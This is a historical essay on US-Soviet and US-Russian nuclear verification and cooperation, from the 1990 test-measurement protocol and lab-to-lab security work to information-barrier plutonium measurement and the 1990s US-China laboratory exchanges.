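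American teams never used these rights at a Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, according to van der Vink and Paine, and the treaty did not come into force until that December. The protocol is therefore better evidence of what two governments that distrusted each other could agree on than of how well the rules worked.

### Measuring around a closed canister

To measure an explosion without seeing the bomb, the visitors needed to know what surrounded it, so the protocol defined a "standard configuration". A vertical hole could be no more than four meters wide, and the bomb had to be in a canister no more than 12 meters long and three meters wide. A barrier at least a meter thick, called the "choke section", sat on top of the canister and restricted the flow of energy upward. The host's pipes and cableways could pass through this barrier, but their combined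 cross-section could not exceed half a square meter. The host also had to fill the empty spaces around the canister with material at least 60 percent as dense as the surrounding rock.

Lamb points out that the hydrodynamic method is accurate only if the geometry of a test is kept within limits. These limits also helped protect secrets, because visitors who knew the arrangement outside the canister had less reason to ask what was inside. They could measure the canister, inspect its whole outer surface and watch the crew lower it into the hole, but they could not look inside it, see design documents or approach the equipment that fired the bomb. In a horizontal tunnel, the host could fix the canister in place while the visitors watched, then take up to 24 hours to load the explosive out of their sight before they resumed watching.

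The visitors' cables went into a separate satellite hole, which was reserved for their equipment and kept it away from the host's. In 1988 the Americans had drilled their own satellite hole at Semipalatinsk, but under the 1990 protocol the host drilled it and could finish before the visitors arrived. For a vertical test, the satellite hole had to be 11 meters from the bomb's hole, plus or minus three. The visitors could then survey both holes to find the exact distance between them, which their yield estimate depended on heavily. A standard test allowed them at most six cables.

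The standard configuration gave hosts less freedom to experiment, because it did not allow a weapons laboratory to use wider pipes for its own instruments or to place a bomb in a large cavity.

### The reference test

A host could still hold an unusual test, but the visitors could then measure it more thoroughly. If the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, they could ask for up to three satellite holes and more kinds of sensor. They could also require a "reference test", a second explosion in the standard configuration, at the host's expense.

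The reference test had to contain a single canister and have a planned yield above 50 kilotons. It had to take place between 300 and 2,000 meters from the unusual test and within 150 meters of its depth, with both explosions on the same side of the water table. The host could hold it before the unusual test or up to 12 months afterward.

The visitors measured the reference test with their cables and recorded both explosions from a distance. Suppose the cables measured 100 kilotons for the reference test, and distant seismic stations recorded the unusual test as 0.1 of a magnitude larger. By Sykes's formula for Shagan River, the unusual test's yield would then be roughly 134 kilotons. Because the explosions were close together, their seismic waves passed through much the same rock, and the correction that had caused years of argument largely canceled out. The visitors could therefore estimate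 the yield of an unusual device without going near it, although they also kept the right to measure it on site.

### Blocking signals from the bomb

A cable beside a nuclear explosion picks up an electromagnetic pulse as the bomb goes off, before the shock wave starts to crush the cable. The visitors needed some of this signal to determine when the explosion began. But the signal came from the device itself, so the host had reason to worry about what other information it might contain.

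The two kinds of signal can be separated because they occur at different times. Lamb writes that the temperature inside the bomb reaches about ten million degrees within a microsecond or so. In Lamb's simplified model, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion in granite takes roughly half a millisecond to travel 11 meters, about 500 times as long, so a recorder that missed the very beginning could still follow the shock wave.

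The protocol required an "anti-intrusiveness device" on every cable running from a satellite hole to the visitors' recorders, to interrupt any signal unrelated to measuring the yield. The host supplied the device from models that both governments had approved, and the visitors installed it while the host's staff watched. Before the final rehearsal, either side could test the device, but neither could touch it unless the other was watching. When everyone left the area before the explosion, the host took sole control of triggering the device. The host could also monitor the "interval of interruption", which suggests that the device worked by cutting the signal for a set time.

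A separate device, the "trigger conditioner", produced a timing signal from the electromagnetic pulse. The visitors could use this signal without interference, and the host could record it. If the visitors asked, the host also had to send them its own electrical pulse marking the moment of the explosion to within a microsecond.

Because the host controlled the interruption, it could have blocked legitimate data. The protocol prohibited this, and the visitors could monitor their equipment electrically and by closed-circuit television after leaving. A host that cut the signal for too long would probably have had to explain a missing measurement, which is harder to pass off as normal than a slightly wrong one.

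After the explosion, both sides entered the recording station together. The visitors made two identical copies of the data. The host chose one, and the visitors kept only the other. The host could then inspect the used equipment alone for 30 days. It had to return everything in the same condition, but erasing the equipment's memory did not count as damage.

### Inspecting the visitors' equipment

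The host had to worry that a recorder contained a hidden spying device, but if the host took it apart, the visitors had to worry that the host would alter it to give a false reading. The same two problems would arise if AI evaluators ran their own test software on a rival's computers.

The main solution was to bring two identical sets of measuring equipment. The idea came from a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation. Wade told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that the United States spent a great deal on equipment and procedures for that treaty, although neither country ever used them.

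Under the 1990 protocol, the host first had up to 45 days to study a sample of every component of the visitors' equipment, along with its electrical diagrams, and to reject anything that threatened safety or secrecy. For each test, the visitors delivered two sealed sets of the main equipment. The host picked one for use, added its own seals and left it closed. It had up to 30 days to take the other set apart with no visitors present.

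If the visitors hid something in only one set, the host had an even chance of choosing that set for inspection, and if they hid it in both, the host was certain to have a copy to examine. The host never opened the set that would make the measurement. For the cables in the satellite hole, the host also shuffled the pieces from both sets at random into two new sets before choosing. It could then check the cables chosen for use, without damaging them, to confirm that they matched the ones it had inspected.

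The visitors could instead bring a single set of equipment, but the host would then inspect the same set they were going to use. After getting it back, the visitors had five days to state in writing whether it worked.

Both sides placed seals on the recording stations whenever the visitors were away, and neither could remove its seals unless the other was watching. In the two hours before everyone left the area for the explosion, two of the host's staff could join the visitors in each recording station to confirm that the equipment was still arranged as agreed.

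### Controlling people and their belongings

Each government submitted a list of up to 300 specialists, and the other had 20 days to object to any name. The specialists had diplomatic immunity, but the host could have a person recalled for breaking the rules. Specialists had to enter the United States through Dulles airport near Washington or Travis Air Force Base in California, and the Soviet Union through one airport in Moscow or one in Leningrad. Equipment could enter only through Travis or Moscow.

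A joint group then met in the host's capital to agree on a schedule for each task. The host therefore knew where the visitors would be and when, and could arrange sensitive work around them. The host controlled the test and did not have to wait if the visitors' equipment failed, but it could not change its timetable in a way that prevented the visitors from doing their work.

At the test site, the visitors could move freely only in areas marked on a map and needed an escort elsewhere. They could not have their own cameras, sound recorders, telescopes or personal computers unless the protocol specifically allowed them. When they wanted a photograph of the canister or the cables, the host's staff took it while they watched, and they could ask for another if the first was inadequate. The host could monitor everything they sent over a satellite telephone.

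Visitors also could not take home soil, plants, water, air, animals, metal objects or loose rock. Analyzing traces of earlier explosions in such samples might have revealed a bomb's design. Visitors could take rock from up to ten depths near the bomb, but only in agreed amounts and with the host's staff involved.

Many of these controls were already in use in 1988. Americans needed an invitation to go inside the orange fence around the Soviet trailers in Nevada, the Los Angeles Times reported, and signs beside the fenced-off cables warned that guards could use deadly force. The United States held six other nuclear tests during the Soviet team's stay and kept the team in Mercury, the site's small town, for each of them. Hosts could also stage work for visitors. Captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* record that workers bundled cables in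 January 1988 purely as a demonstration for the Soviet delegation.

### Was the American method intrusive?

The Reagan administration argued, in words Lamb quotes, that hydrodynamic measurement could find the yield "without danger of compromising other sensitive information" about the device. Soviet officials had objected to how close the method brought foreigners to the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, published during the December 1987 summit. They preferred seismic measurements made at a distance.

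Part of the disagreement was over what counted as intrusive. American officials mainly argued that a yield measurement need not reveal a bomb's design. Critics were also concerned that foreigners would have to spend weeks at a secret site. Lamb, who thought the method could work if the two countries cooperated closely, still called it more intrusive than seismic monitoring. While the experiment was under way, Wade likewise told the Los Angeles Times that admitting foreigners to secret sites worried military leaders and was expensive and slow, so the United States was still trying to improve its seismic methods.

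Van der Vink and Paine considered the access largely unnecessary. They write that both governments had intended in the 1970s to rely mainly on seismic measurements, and that opponents of a test ban later exaggerated their uncertainty. The administration's best reply was that a country could disguise the size of an explosion from distant stations, while Paul Robinson, its chief negotiator, said hydrodynamic measurement left little room to conceal the yield.

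The American method could probably protect bomb designs well enough, but only with a great deal of added equipment and supervision. The 1990 protocol provided for a device to block signals other than yield data, which suggests that the cables could have carried more. Seismic measurement required far fewer visitors near anything secret. At the seismic stations, the host's staff could watch the visitors install and calibrate their instruments, but otherwise needed an invitation to be present.

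### What the visitors learned about each other

Wade told the Los Angeles Times that the rock cores Americans brought back gave them their first Soviet geological data. The Americans took longer to learn about the Soviets themselves. Wade had asked Igor Palenykh, the leader of the first Soviet delegation, to keep to friendly themes when it landed in Las Vegas in January 1988. As Wade told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Palenykh instead told reporters, in effect, that the Soviets did not want to be there, did not trust the United States and did not believe the measurements would work.

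Participants later described a considerable change in attitudes. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories, wrote for Lab-to-Lab that the two sides built trust by working step by step. He remembered an American at Semipalatinsk who had imagined Soviet people quite differently and now could not see how the two countries could start a war. People who volunteer memories for a project celebrating cooperation are likely to have valued it, so the more skeptical participants may be missing.

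The only breach reported during the preparations was by Americans. On July 17, 1988, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock in crates that a US official and two contractor employees had packed with their personal belongings. American officials called it a misunderstanding, and the State Department said the three would not return to the site. The agreement allowed unrestricted searches, which worked at least in this case. The two countries were officially exchanging rock at the time, so the offense was how the Americans had obtained it.

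No public record appears to show that either side lost a bomb design through the experiment. That is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a government that had learned a secret would have had good reason to keep quiet. Both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. The 1990 protocol also required both governments' consent to publish the visitors' measurements, so outsiders would have had little chance to check what the instruments recorded.

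## How did American and Russian weapons laboratories work together without opening their secrets?

The agreements of 1988 and 1990 governed visits to a test site for a single measurement. After the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, American and Russian weapons scientists kept working together for more than twenty years, often in places more sensitive than a test site. No treaty set out what each side could see, so they mostly settled that in contracts, one project at a time. Participants called this lab-to-lab cooperation because the laboratories dealt with each other directly, with their governments' approval.

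The American government was by then more worried about Russian weakness than Russian strength. Russia had inherited tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, over a million kilograms of fissile material and about a million employees, according to Siegfried Hecker's *Nuclear cooperation essential*. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, and led its work with the Russians. He told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that about six kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, while one made from highly enriched uranium needs several times as much. A theft far too small to show up in the national totals could therefore have supplied a bomb.

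### From joint science to nuclear material

In December 1991 James Watkins, the US energy secretary, asked the directors of the American laboratories how to keep Russian scientists from selling their skills abroad. Hecker suggested asking the Russians. The following February the directors of Russia's two weapon design laboratories came to Los Alamos and Livermore, the other main American design laboratory. Later that month Hecker and Livermore's director flew to Sarov and Snezhinsk, closed cities that Soviet maps had left out. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of the Americans involved, describes how the two groups drew up a list of joint projects in an office at Snezhinsk. The list covered scientific experiments, weapon safety, arms control and the control of nuclear material. The Americans signed it on condition that nothing was binding until Washington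 approved.

Watkins approved only scientific cooperation. Any other joint work had to go through the committees that ran the Nunn-Lugar program, for which Congress had just set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

The laboratories began with pulsed power, which uses explosives to compress a magnetic field, producing extremely strong fields or electric currents. Scientists at Los Alamos and Sarov had been reading each other's papers on it since the 1960s. In the first contracts, signed in October 1992, Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for a test of a large generator at Sarov and another $100,000 for five generators to use in New Mexico. The Department of Energy would not pay, so Los Alamos used its own research budget. The deal was a bargain, since copying a single Russian generator had cost Los Alamos almost $300,000 in the early 1980s. The joint experiments took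 place in September and October 1993, and for the second series Russian scientists worked inside the secure area at Los Alamos for the first time.

Official talks on securing nuclear material, meanwhile, made little progress. Messages between the governments went through so many committees that each exchange took months, according to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 history based partly on interviews. In September 1993 the governments finally agreed on a first project, securing a production line for reactor fuel at the Elektrostal plant. The line handled low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a bomb, and the agreement left out the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium elsewhere at the plant.

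In April 1994, a day after Congress questioned him about reported thefts, Charles Curtis, a new under secretary of energy, asked Hecker what he wanted to do. Hecker asked for $2 million to start a lab-to-lab program on nuclear material. Steve Younger, a Los Alamos physicist, called Radi Il'kaev at Sarov, who got the necessary permission from Moscow over a weekend. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988, was now Russia's minister of atomic energy. Hecker and the director of Sarov signed the first six contracts that June.

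### What the laboratories installed at Sarov

The work was called material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). Protection means keeping intruders out, control means restricting who can handle or move the material, and accounting means knowing how much there should be and checking that it is there.

Soviet plants were good at keeping intruders out. Sarov had a double fence around the entire city. But the Americans learned that the plants kept huge numbers of paper records that nobody checked and that weren't designed for taking inventory. A plant that produced more plutonium than its plan required would set the surplus aside in case of a later shortfall, and the staff could forget where it was. When Hecker visited Sarov to sign the contracts, he asked its director, Vladimir Belugin, how he knew that workers weren't carrying plutonium out in their lunchboxes. Belugin first said it could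 not happen because the punishment would be so severe. When Hecker pressed him, he conceded it was a problem.

The laboratories therefore built a working demonstration at Sarov of a system for detecting theft by staff. It included a mock-up of an area for assembling and taking apart weapons. All the equipment fed into central computers, which raised an alarm throughout the system when they detected an unauthorized change. Specialists from both laboratories wrote the plan in both languages and chose the equipment together, half of it Russian and half American. They could move quickly because several of them had been discussing such systems since August 1992, for a storage site that the official program had failed to get started. Construction began within two months of the contracts, and the system was running by January 1995.

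The US Department of Energy paid for the work and let the laboratories buy Russian labor and equipment. The Pentagon, which had run the official program, had wanted to spend all the money in the United States. Buying in Russia gave the Russians practice in making and maintaining equipment for the sites Americans could not enter.

The Sarov system was a demonstration for other managers and did not secure the whole site. The laboratories also installed a system at a building in everyday use, Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research center in Moscow. The building held highly enriched uranium, which had been protected by a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman. The new system was largely complete by the end of 1994. Talmadge puts the cost of this first round of work at less than $2 million.

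### How far the work spread

American funding for MPC&A rose to more than $40 million in fiscal year 1995, almost $115 million in 1997 and over $170 million in 2001. The lab-to-lab program and the official one ran side by side until 1997, when the Department of Energy merged them. A third program, for the Russian navy, stayed largely separate. The table gives Talmadge's count of the sites where each program had started work, and her rating of how much dangerous material the sites held.

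| Program | Sites where work had begun | Importance of the material there |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-to-lab | 9 by the end of 1996 | High at 5, moderate at 4 |
| Government-to-government | 17 by 1997 | High at 1, moderate at 7, low at 9 |
| Naval | Every site with fissile material by January 2001; 41 of 42 weapon sites during 2001 | Not rated |

These figures show only where work had begun. Talmadge reports that by early 2005, after 13 years and more than a billion dollars, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union. At that pace, finishing would have taken another 13 years.

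### Keeping secrets from day to day

Younger's first task in 1992 was to decide what the two laboratories could not discuss. At a meeting in Moscow, the Russians gave him a list of proposed topics and asked for comments by morning. He crossed out large sections that were sensitive or classified. The Russians had wanted to work on nuclear subjects with the other nuclear superpower, but starting with pulsed power gave both laboratories something worthwhile to do while their governments decided whether to allow more.

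The contracts also reduced how much each side had to reveal. Los Alamos paid when the Russians delivered the work and did not check how they spent the money, so it had no need to send auditors through a secret institute. The Russians closely watched the Americans who did visit. In August 1993 they took a group to see the large generator in one of the most tightly guarded areas at Sarov, behind more fences than Younger could count. Technicians surrounded the visitors and bumped into anyone who strayed even twenty feet from it.

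Both governments controlled who could travel. The US State Department had to approve American trips, and Russia's security service, the FSB, kept officials inside the nuclear institutes as deputy directors for security. In the mid-1990s Russian scientists brought the FSB into their early planning, which made a later veto less likely. By the end of the decade the FSB had tightened its controls, and even Americans who had visited many times waited six weeks for a visa. Access could also depend on reciprocity. At Mayak, a large plutonium site, the Russians let Americans into an area only if Russians had been able to visit the equivalent area at Hanford, an American plutonium site.

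Export controls were a separate safeguard, and they failed once. The Sarov laboratory bought sixteen IBM computers in violation of US export law and used them for weapon design. Congress threatened to end the cooperative programs. In 1998 the two governments agreed to move the machines to a new civilian computing center, which the United States would help pay for, in the open part of the city.

*Epilogue*, Hecker's closing chapter in a 2016 collection by Russian and American participants, claims that all this work compromised neither side's national security information. Hecker gives no evidence for that, and the lack of public reports of a compromise proves as little here as it did for the 1988 experiment. Each side did learn about the other's abilities. Hecker told Phippen that during the 1992 visit the Russians showed off three-dimensional calculations of implosions, the inward explosions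 that set off a bomb. The Americans had expected to be well ahead because Hecker thought their computers were about a thousand times better. The Russians chose to show this work, but doing so still revealed to a rival how capable they were.

### Rooms the Americans could not enter

Russian law barred Americans from the most sensitive buildings at the weapons laboratories. In the fall of 1995 the two sides agreed that the Russians could install the security equipment there themselves and then supply "assurances" in the form of written certificates from Russian officials, technical reports, and photographs and videotape of the equipment in use, with other measures added as needed at each site. Work then began in some of the most vulnerable buildings at Sarov and Snezhinsk. In the winter of 1997–98 the US Department of Energy and the Russian atomic energy ministry agreed in writing to use the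 same method at the four plants that assembled and dismantled Russian warheads. Each plant held thousands of kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, if not more.

The arrangement broke down in 1999, after a team the Department of Energy had set up to review every project insisted on physical access. An internal report warned that without access the department had less assurance that the upgrades "were justified, properly installed, used, and maintained". The department then refused to sign new contracts at the two design laboratories and the four warhead plants unless Russia let Americans in, which it did not. That October the two countries signed another agreement that explicitly accepted assurances, but the department still withheld the work.

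Talmadge blames American officials for demanding something Russian law did not allow. The officials did have reasons for the demand. A video can prove that a sensor exists, but someone who has never seen the building can't tell from a video whether the sensor is in the right place or whether the guards will leave it switched on. The department also had to account to Congress for the money. But the internal report had listed other ways to judge the work, including data from the equipment and comparison with similar American plants.

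The stronger objection to the ultimatum is that it demanded more evidence than a nuclear security program needed. Russia had its own reasons to stop thefts, so the Americans mainly needed to know that their money had bought working equipment. They asked for evidence closer to what an inspector needs when the host may be cheating, and as a result, some of the most dangerous material in Russia went without new protection.

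The Russian navy gave American teams more access than the weapons laboratories did. American and Russian specialists assessed each naval site together before and after the upgrades, with no formal inspections. According to US government auditors whom Talmadge cites, in January 2001 American teams had no physical access to 73 percent of the relevant buildings at the Russian weapons laboratories and 12 percent at civilian sites. At naval fuel sites they had access to every building.

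### How an information barrier works

Assurances do little to verify what is inside a sealed container. This became important in the mid-1990s, when the United States and Russia declared some of their weapon plutonium surplus and began to discuss how to prove that it would never go back into bombs. From 1996 to 2002, they worked on verification with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world. This project, the Trilateral Initiative, ran alongside the security work.

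The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries acquire them, and IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so the inspectors could not see the shape, exact mass or composition of a weapon part. *The Trilateral Initiative*, by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes how the three parties first looked for an instrument that physically could not pick up secrets. They found none, so they decided to take full measurements and hide the readings behind an "information barrier", equipment that shows the inspector only an agreed answer.

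They also settled for a modest goal. The system would not try to prove that an object was a warhead or came from one. It would answer three questions about a sealed container:

1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade, meaning that it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239?
3. Does the mass of plutonium exceed an agreed threshold?

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The team included specialists from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sarov and the IAEA. The operator puts the container in a shielded chamber and closes the door, and a germanium detector records the gamma rays coming from the container. Each isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so this reading shows whether plutonium is present and the ratio of the two isotopes.

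A second instrument counts neutrons and records how many arrive almost together, because a nucleus that splits releases several at once. In plutonium these bursts come mainly from plutonium-240, so the count gives a rough estimate of that isotope's mass. Dividing this mass by the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 gives the mass of plutonium-239. For example, if the container holds 140 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.07, it also holds about two kilograms of plutonium-239.

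A computer compares these results with public thresholds and turns on a green or red light for each question. The lights reveal only whether each result is above or below its threshold.

Several features protect the host's secrets. The computer has no hard drive. Its programs are stored in read-only memory, and the readings are stored in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Shielding stops stray electromagnetic signals, and the link to the lights carries data in one direction only. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the "security watchdog" cuts the power.

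The inspector, conversely, worries that the host has rigged the machine to show green for anything. The machine therefore also has an open mode, in which the inspector can measure unclassified plutonium of known composition and see all the readings. The measuring equipment is connected to the security circuits only through the power supply, so it should work the same way in both modes. If its readings are correct in open mode, the lights should also be correct when the readings are hidden.

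The designers acknowledged a weakness in that reasoning. The test samples have to be unclassified, so they may differ considerably from the objects the machine is meant to check. Secrecy also made the machines hard to repair. Two American prototypes, demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, so the engineers took a long time to find them. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through a link that would prevent tampering.

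### The 2009 test at Sarov

The Sarov laboratory later built a full version, called AVNG, with American money. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, describe the trial that Russian and American scientists held there in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area. The American observers sat outside it in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work.

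The Americans needed to know that the video was genuine and recent. Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also asked by telephone for the operators to smile and wave at the camera, noted the time, and checked the recording for the gesture. At one point they chose which plutonium sample to measure next.

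The laboratories had prepared four samples, and the mass threshold was two kilograms. By the agreed rules, three of them should have produced these lights:

| Sample | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | Above 2 kilograms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kilograms, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kilogram, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kilogram, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

Kondratov and colleagues report that the system showed the correct lights every time, including for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The system also shut down properly when the operators opened a door, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop. Their paper does not describe any measurement of the fourth sample, which weighed two kilograms and had a ratio of 0.10. Both values were exactly at the thresholds, where a small error could change the result.

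To test the secure mode, the operators filled in the grooves that marked a container as unclassified, so that the machine would treat ordinary test plutonium as secret. The trial therefore gave good evidence that the barrier worked as its builders intended and that observers can follow a measurement from outside a closed area. It gave weaker evidence that the machine would detect cheating by the host, because the Russians had built the machine and were not trying to cheat.

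### Why the barrier never went into routine use

In September 2002 the parties to the Trilateral Initiative declared the work a success and ended it. Shea writes that in November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement, and that their experts had largely settled how the first inspections would work at one storage site in each country. But the Bush administration had rejected a disarmament program that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than Yeltsin's had been. A separate 2000 deal on disposing of surplus plutonium had also drawn attention away from the initiative.

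Shea quotes the final report's finding that no technical problem stood in the way. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that politics was the main obstacle but adds that the parties had not agreed on when material counted as permanently out of military use, had no official cost estimate, and had developed the method only for plutonium.

The parties also hadn't settled how each would trust the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the United States and Russia would want to examine it by methods they would not disclose, and might reject it without explanation or never return it. If they did return it, the IAEA would have to check that nobody had altered it. The parties agreed in principle to design, build and test the machines together. But the American and Russian laboratories had cooperated on the machine at Sarov without the IAEA, so the IAEA would still have had to examine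 it.

The project may have stopped because neither government had promised to submit any particular amount of plutonium. Stopping broke no commitment, and no deadline forced them to resolve their remaining differences. Cost is less likely to have been decisive, since an unofficial estimate put it at $10 million a year, when the United States was spending over $170 million a year on MPC&A.

### Did trust between scientists make the program succeed?

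In the 2016 *Epilogue*, Hecker writes that none of the disasters the West had feared in Russia's nuclear complex happened. Thieves stole no weapons and very little nuclear material, and few experts took their knowledge abroad. He gives much of the credit to direct cooperation between scientists, who understood the dangers best and came to trust one another.

The absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show what prevented it. Hecker's other accounts give credit to more people. In *Nuclear cooperation essential* he attributes the outcome largely to the dedication and patriotism of Russian nuclear workers, with help from American government programs, private organizations and the laboratories. He told Phippen that the feared exodus never happened because the scientists were patriotic and willing to endure terrible conditions. If that is right, much of the danger might have passed without any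 American help. Joseph Pilat, a Los Alamos policy specialist, raised similar doubts in Los Alamos Science in 1996. He said that people had initially exaggerated the risk of an exodus and were also exaggerating the risk of theft.

Talmadge has better evidence for the value of trust, because she compares programs that ran at the same time. In the early 1990s the laboratories made progress within months, while official negotiators made none in years. After 1997 the general program slowed despite having far more money, while the naval program kept going. Poor relations between Washington and Moscow can't easily explain that difference, because they affected both programs.

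She attributes this to officials gaining too much influence relative to scientists. In her view, governments should set goals, find money and coordinate the work, and scientists should negotiate and carry out the projects. After 1997 the Department of Energy pushed laboratory staff out of management and wrote standard guidelines without consulting the Russians. It then applied the guidelines to projects already under way, and froze or canceled some of them. In the naval program, the same small group of Americans stayed on, partly because the Russians refused to work with anyone else.

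Department officials, however, told Talmadge they thought the laboratories had chosen buildings almost at random, sometimes picked projects to build trust rather than to secure material, and promoted their own products. Talmadge accepts that the program needed more supervision after growing from $2 million to more than $100 million a year.

Her comparison also has limits. The naval program was small, had a determined defender in the US Senate, and worked with a navy that had unusual independence. Thefts of naval fuel in the early 1990s may have made the navy's commanders more eager for help, though she points out that thefts elsewhere had no such effect. The FSB and the Department of Energy were also tightening their control at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much harm each did.

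She rejects the idea that progress slowed because the easy work came first, since the laboratories started at some of Russia's most sensitive sites. But the laboratories may have started with the easier buildings within those sites. The Sarov demonstration was much simpler than securing every store of plutonium there, and most of the buildings at the weapons laboratories were still closed to Americans in 2001.

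Trust probably did speed up the work, but only where people in power let it. Hecker needed Curtis, and Il'kaev needed Moscow's permission. Events after Talmadge's article fit this reading. At a summit in Bratislava in February 2005, Bush and Putin agreed to speed up security upgrades. By the end of 2008, the two countries had finished most of the upgrades on the agreed list, about ten years sooner than they would have at the pace Talmadge had projected, although the list did not cover every building with dangerous material. Pressure from the top had sped up the work after years of middle-level supervision had failed to do so.

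### What Russia's poverty contributed

Before they were desperate, Russian weapons scientists had already offered to work with the Americans. In 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii, a leading physicist at Sarov, wrote to a colleague at Los Alamos to propose joint experiments, and in 1990 scientists at Snezhinsk gave American visitors a list of 13 topics. The Russians wanted recognition abroad and thought that working with Los Alamos would help them win support from their own government.

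By 1992 the Russians also needed money. Their institutes had missed paydays, inflation was high, and Younger recalled that a scientist with a diabetic child might be unable to buy insulin. In August 1993 Belugin took Younger aside, with no security staff present, and told him that Sarov had received nothing from the American promises and that his institute would have to do something else if the United States would not help. Younger passed this on to Senator Pete Domenici, who warned the Senate that America was driving Russian scientists "into the hands of the Chinese". Congress approved $35 million for partnerships between Russian institutes and American industry.

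Because the Russian laboratories were poor, small sums paid for a lot of work, which helps explain how the first projects achieved so much for less than $2 million. The Russians still insisted on being treated as equals, and Pavlovskii said they did not want welfare. The Soviet collapse also weakened potential opponents of the work. Talmadge notes that in 1992 and 1993 the Russian state was too disorganized to stop Mikhailov from approving whatever he liked.

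Money alone did not buy access, however. In 1999, Russia refused to open its most secret buildings even though American spending was still rising. As the Russian state recovered, it became choosier about the help it would accept. Hecker writes in the *Epilogue* that by the time most contacts stopped in 2014, Moscow still welcomed joint science and civilian nuclear energy projects but no longer wanted American help with security at its own nuclear sites.

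## Why did the US–Chinese laboratory exchanges of the 1990s collapse?

In June 1994, the month he signed the first security contracts at Sarov, Siegfried Hecker took a proposal to Washington for working with China's nuclear weapons laboratories. A small exchange program began the next year. It stopped in early 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and attempts to restart it failed.

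The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Hecker (2026), one of the program's founders. He argues that the accusations ended work that was useful to both countries. He is partly defending his own record, since he directed Los Alamos, the laboratory at the center of the spy scandal, from 1986 to 1997.

### The first visits

The contacts began with physics in July 1978, when a delegation of 12 Chinese scientists stopped at Los Alamos on a tour of American laboratories. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk on analyzing the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people even in China knew that he had close ties to the country's nuclear weapons program. At a Washington reception the following January, another Chinese scientist, Wang Ganchang, asked Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, what his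 interests were. Agnew replied, "Defense science," not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb.

Yang later invited Agnew to China, and Agnew agreed to go if he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. In 1982 he became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels, told his hosts he was interested in geology and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyze. The hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and by his own account he told them very little.

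In June 1990, at Yang's invitation, five more Americans visited Lop Nur and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. John Hopkins, who led the weapons program at Los Alamos, and his wife Adele, a chemist, were weapons scientists. The other three worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker says the hosts knew that only the Hopkinses were full members of the weapons program, and he calls the access the group received extraordinary. Visits like these supplied the details of rock and tunnel depth that, according to Pan, later made American estimates of Chinese test yields more precise.

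The Chinese were learning from the Americans too. In 1988 Yang brought five CAEP scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Hecker thinks they mainly wanted to see how American laboratories attracted good people and organized research, because that knowledge stays useful much longer than any single fact about a warhead. CAEP later opened its own graduate school and apparently copied the American method of maintaining warheads without testing them.

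Hecker uses this to answer people who think China built its arsenal mainly by theft, but it also weakens his case for the exchanges. If he is right, ordinary conversation gave lasting help to a rival's weapons program, and guarding classified documents would not have prevented it.

### A narrow program under close supervision

In February 1994 Yang brought another group to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories. The group included Hu Side, who was about to become director of CAEP, and General Qian Shaojun, a senior officer in the military commission that oversaw CAEP. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

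Hecker made his first trip to China a month later. The Soviet collapse had left Russian nuclear material poorly guarded, and he wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), the civilian institute near Beijing, he found safety and security practices lax or nonexistent.

Charles Curtis, who had backed the Russian program at the Department of Energy, also supported a Chinese one. In July, Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, wrote to ask the Department of Energy to begin scientific contacts. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, dates the program from this letter. Einhorn suggested limiting the work at first to arms control and nonproliferation and adding other subjects case by case.

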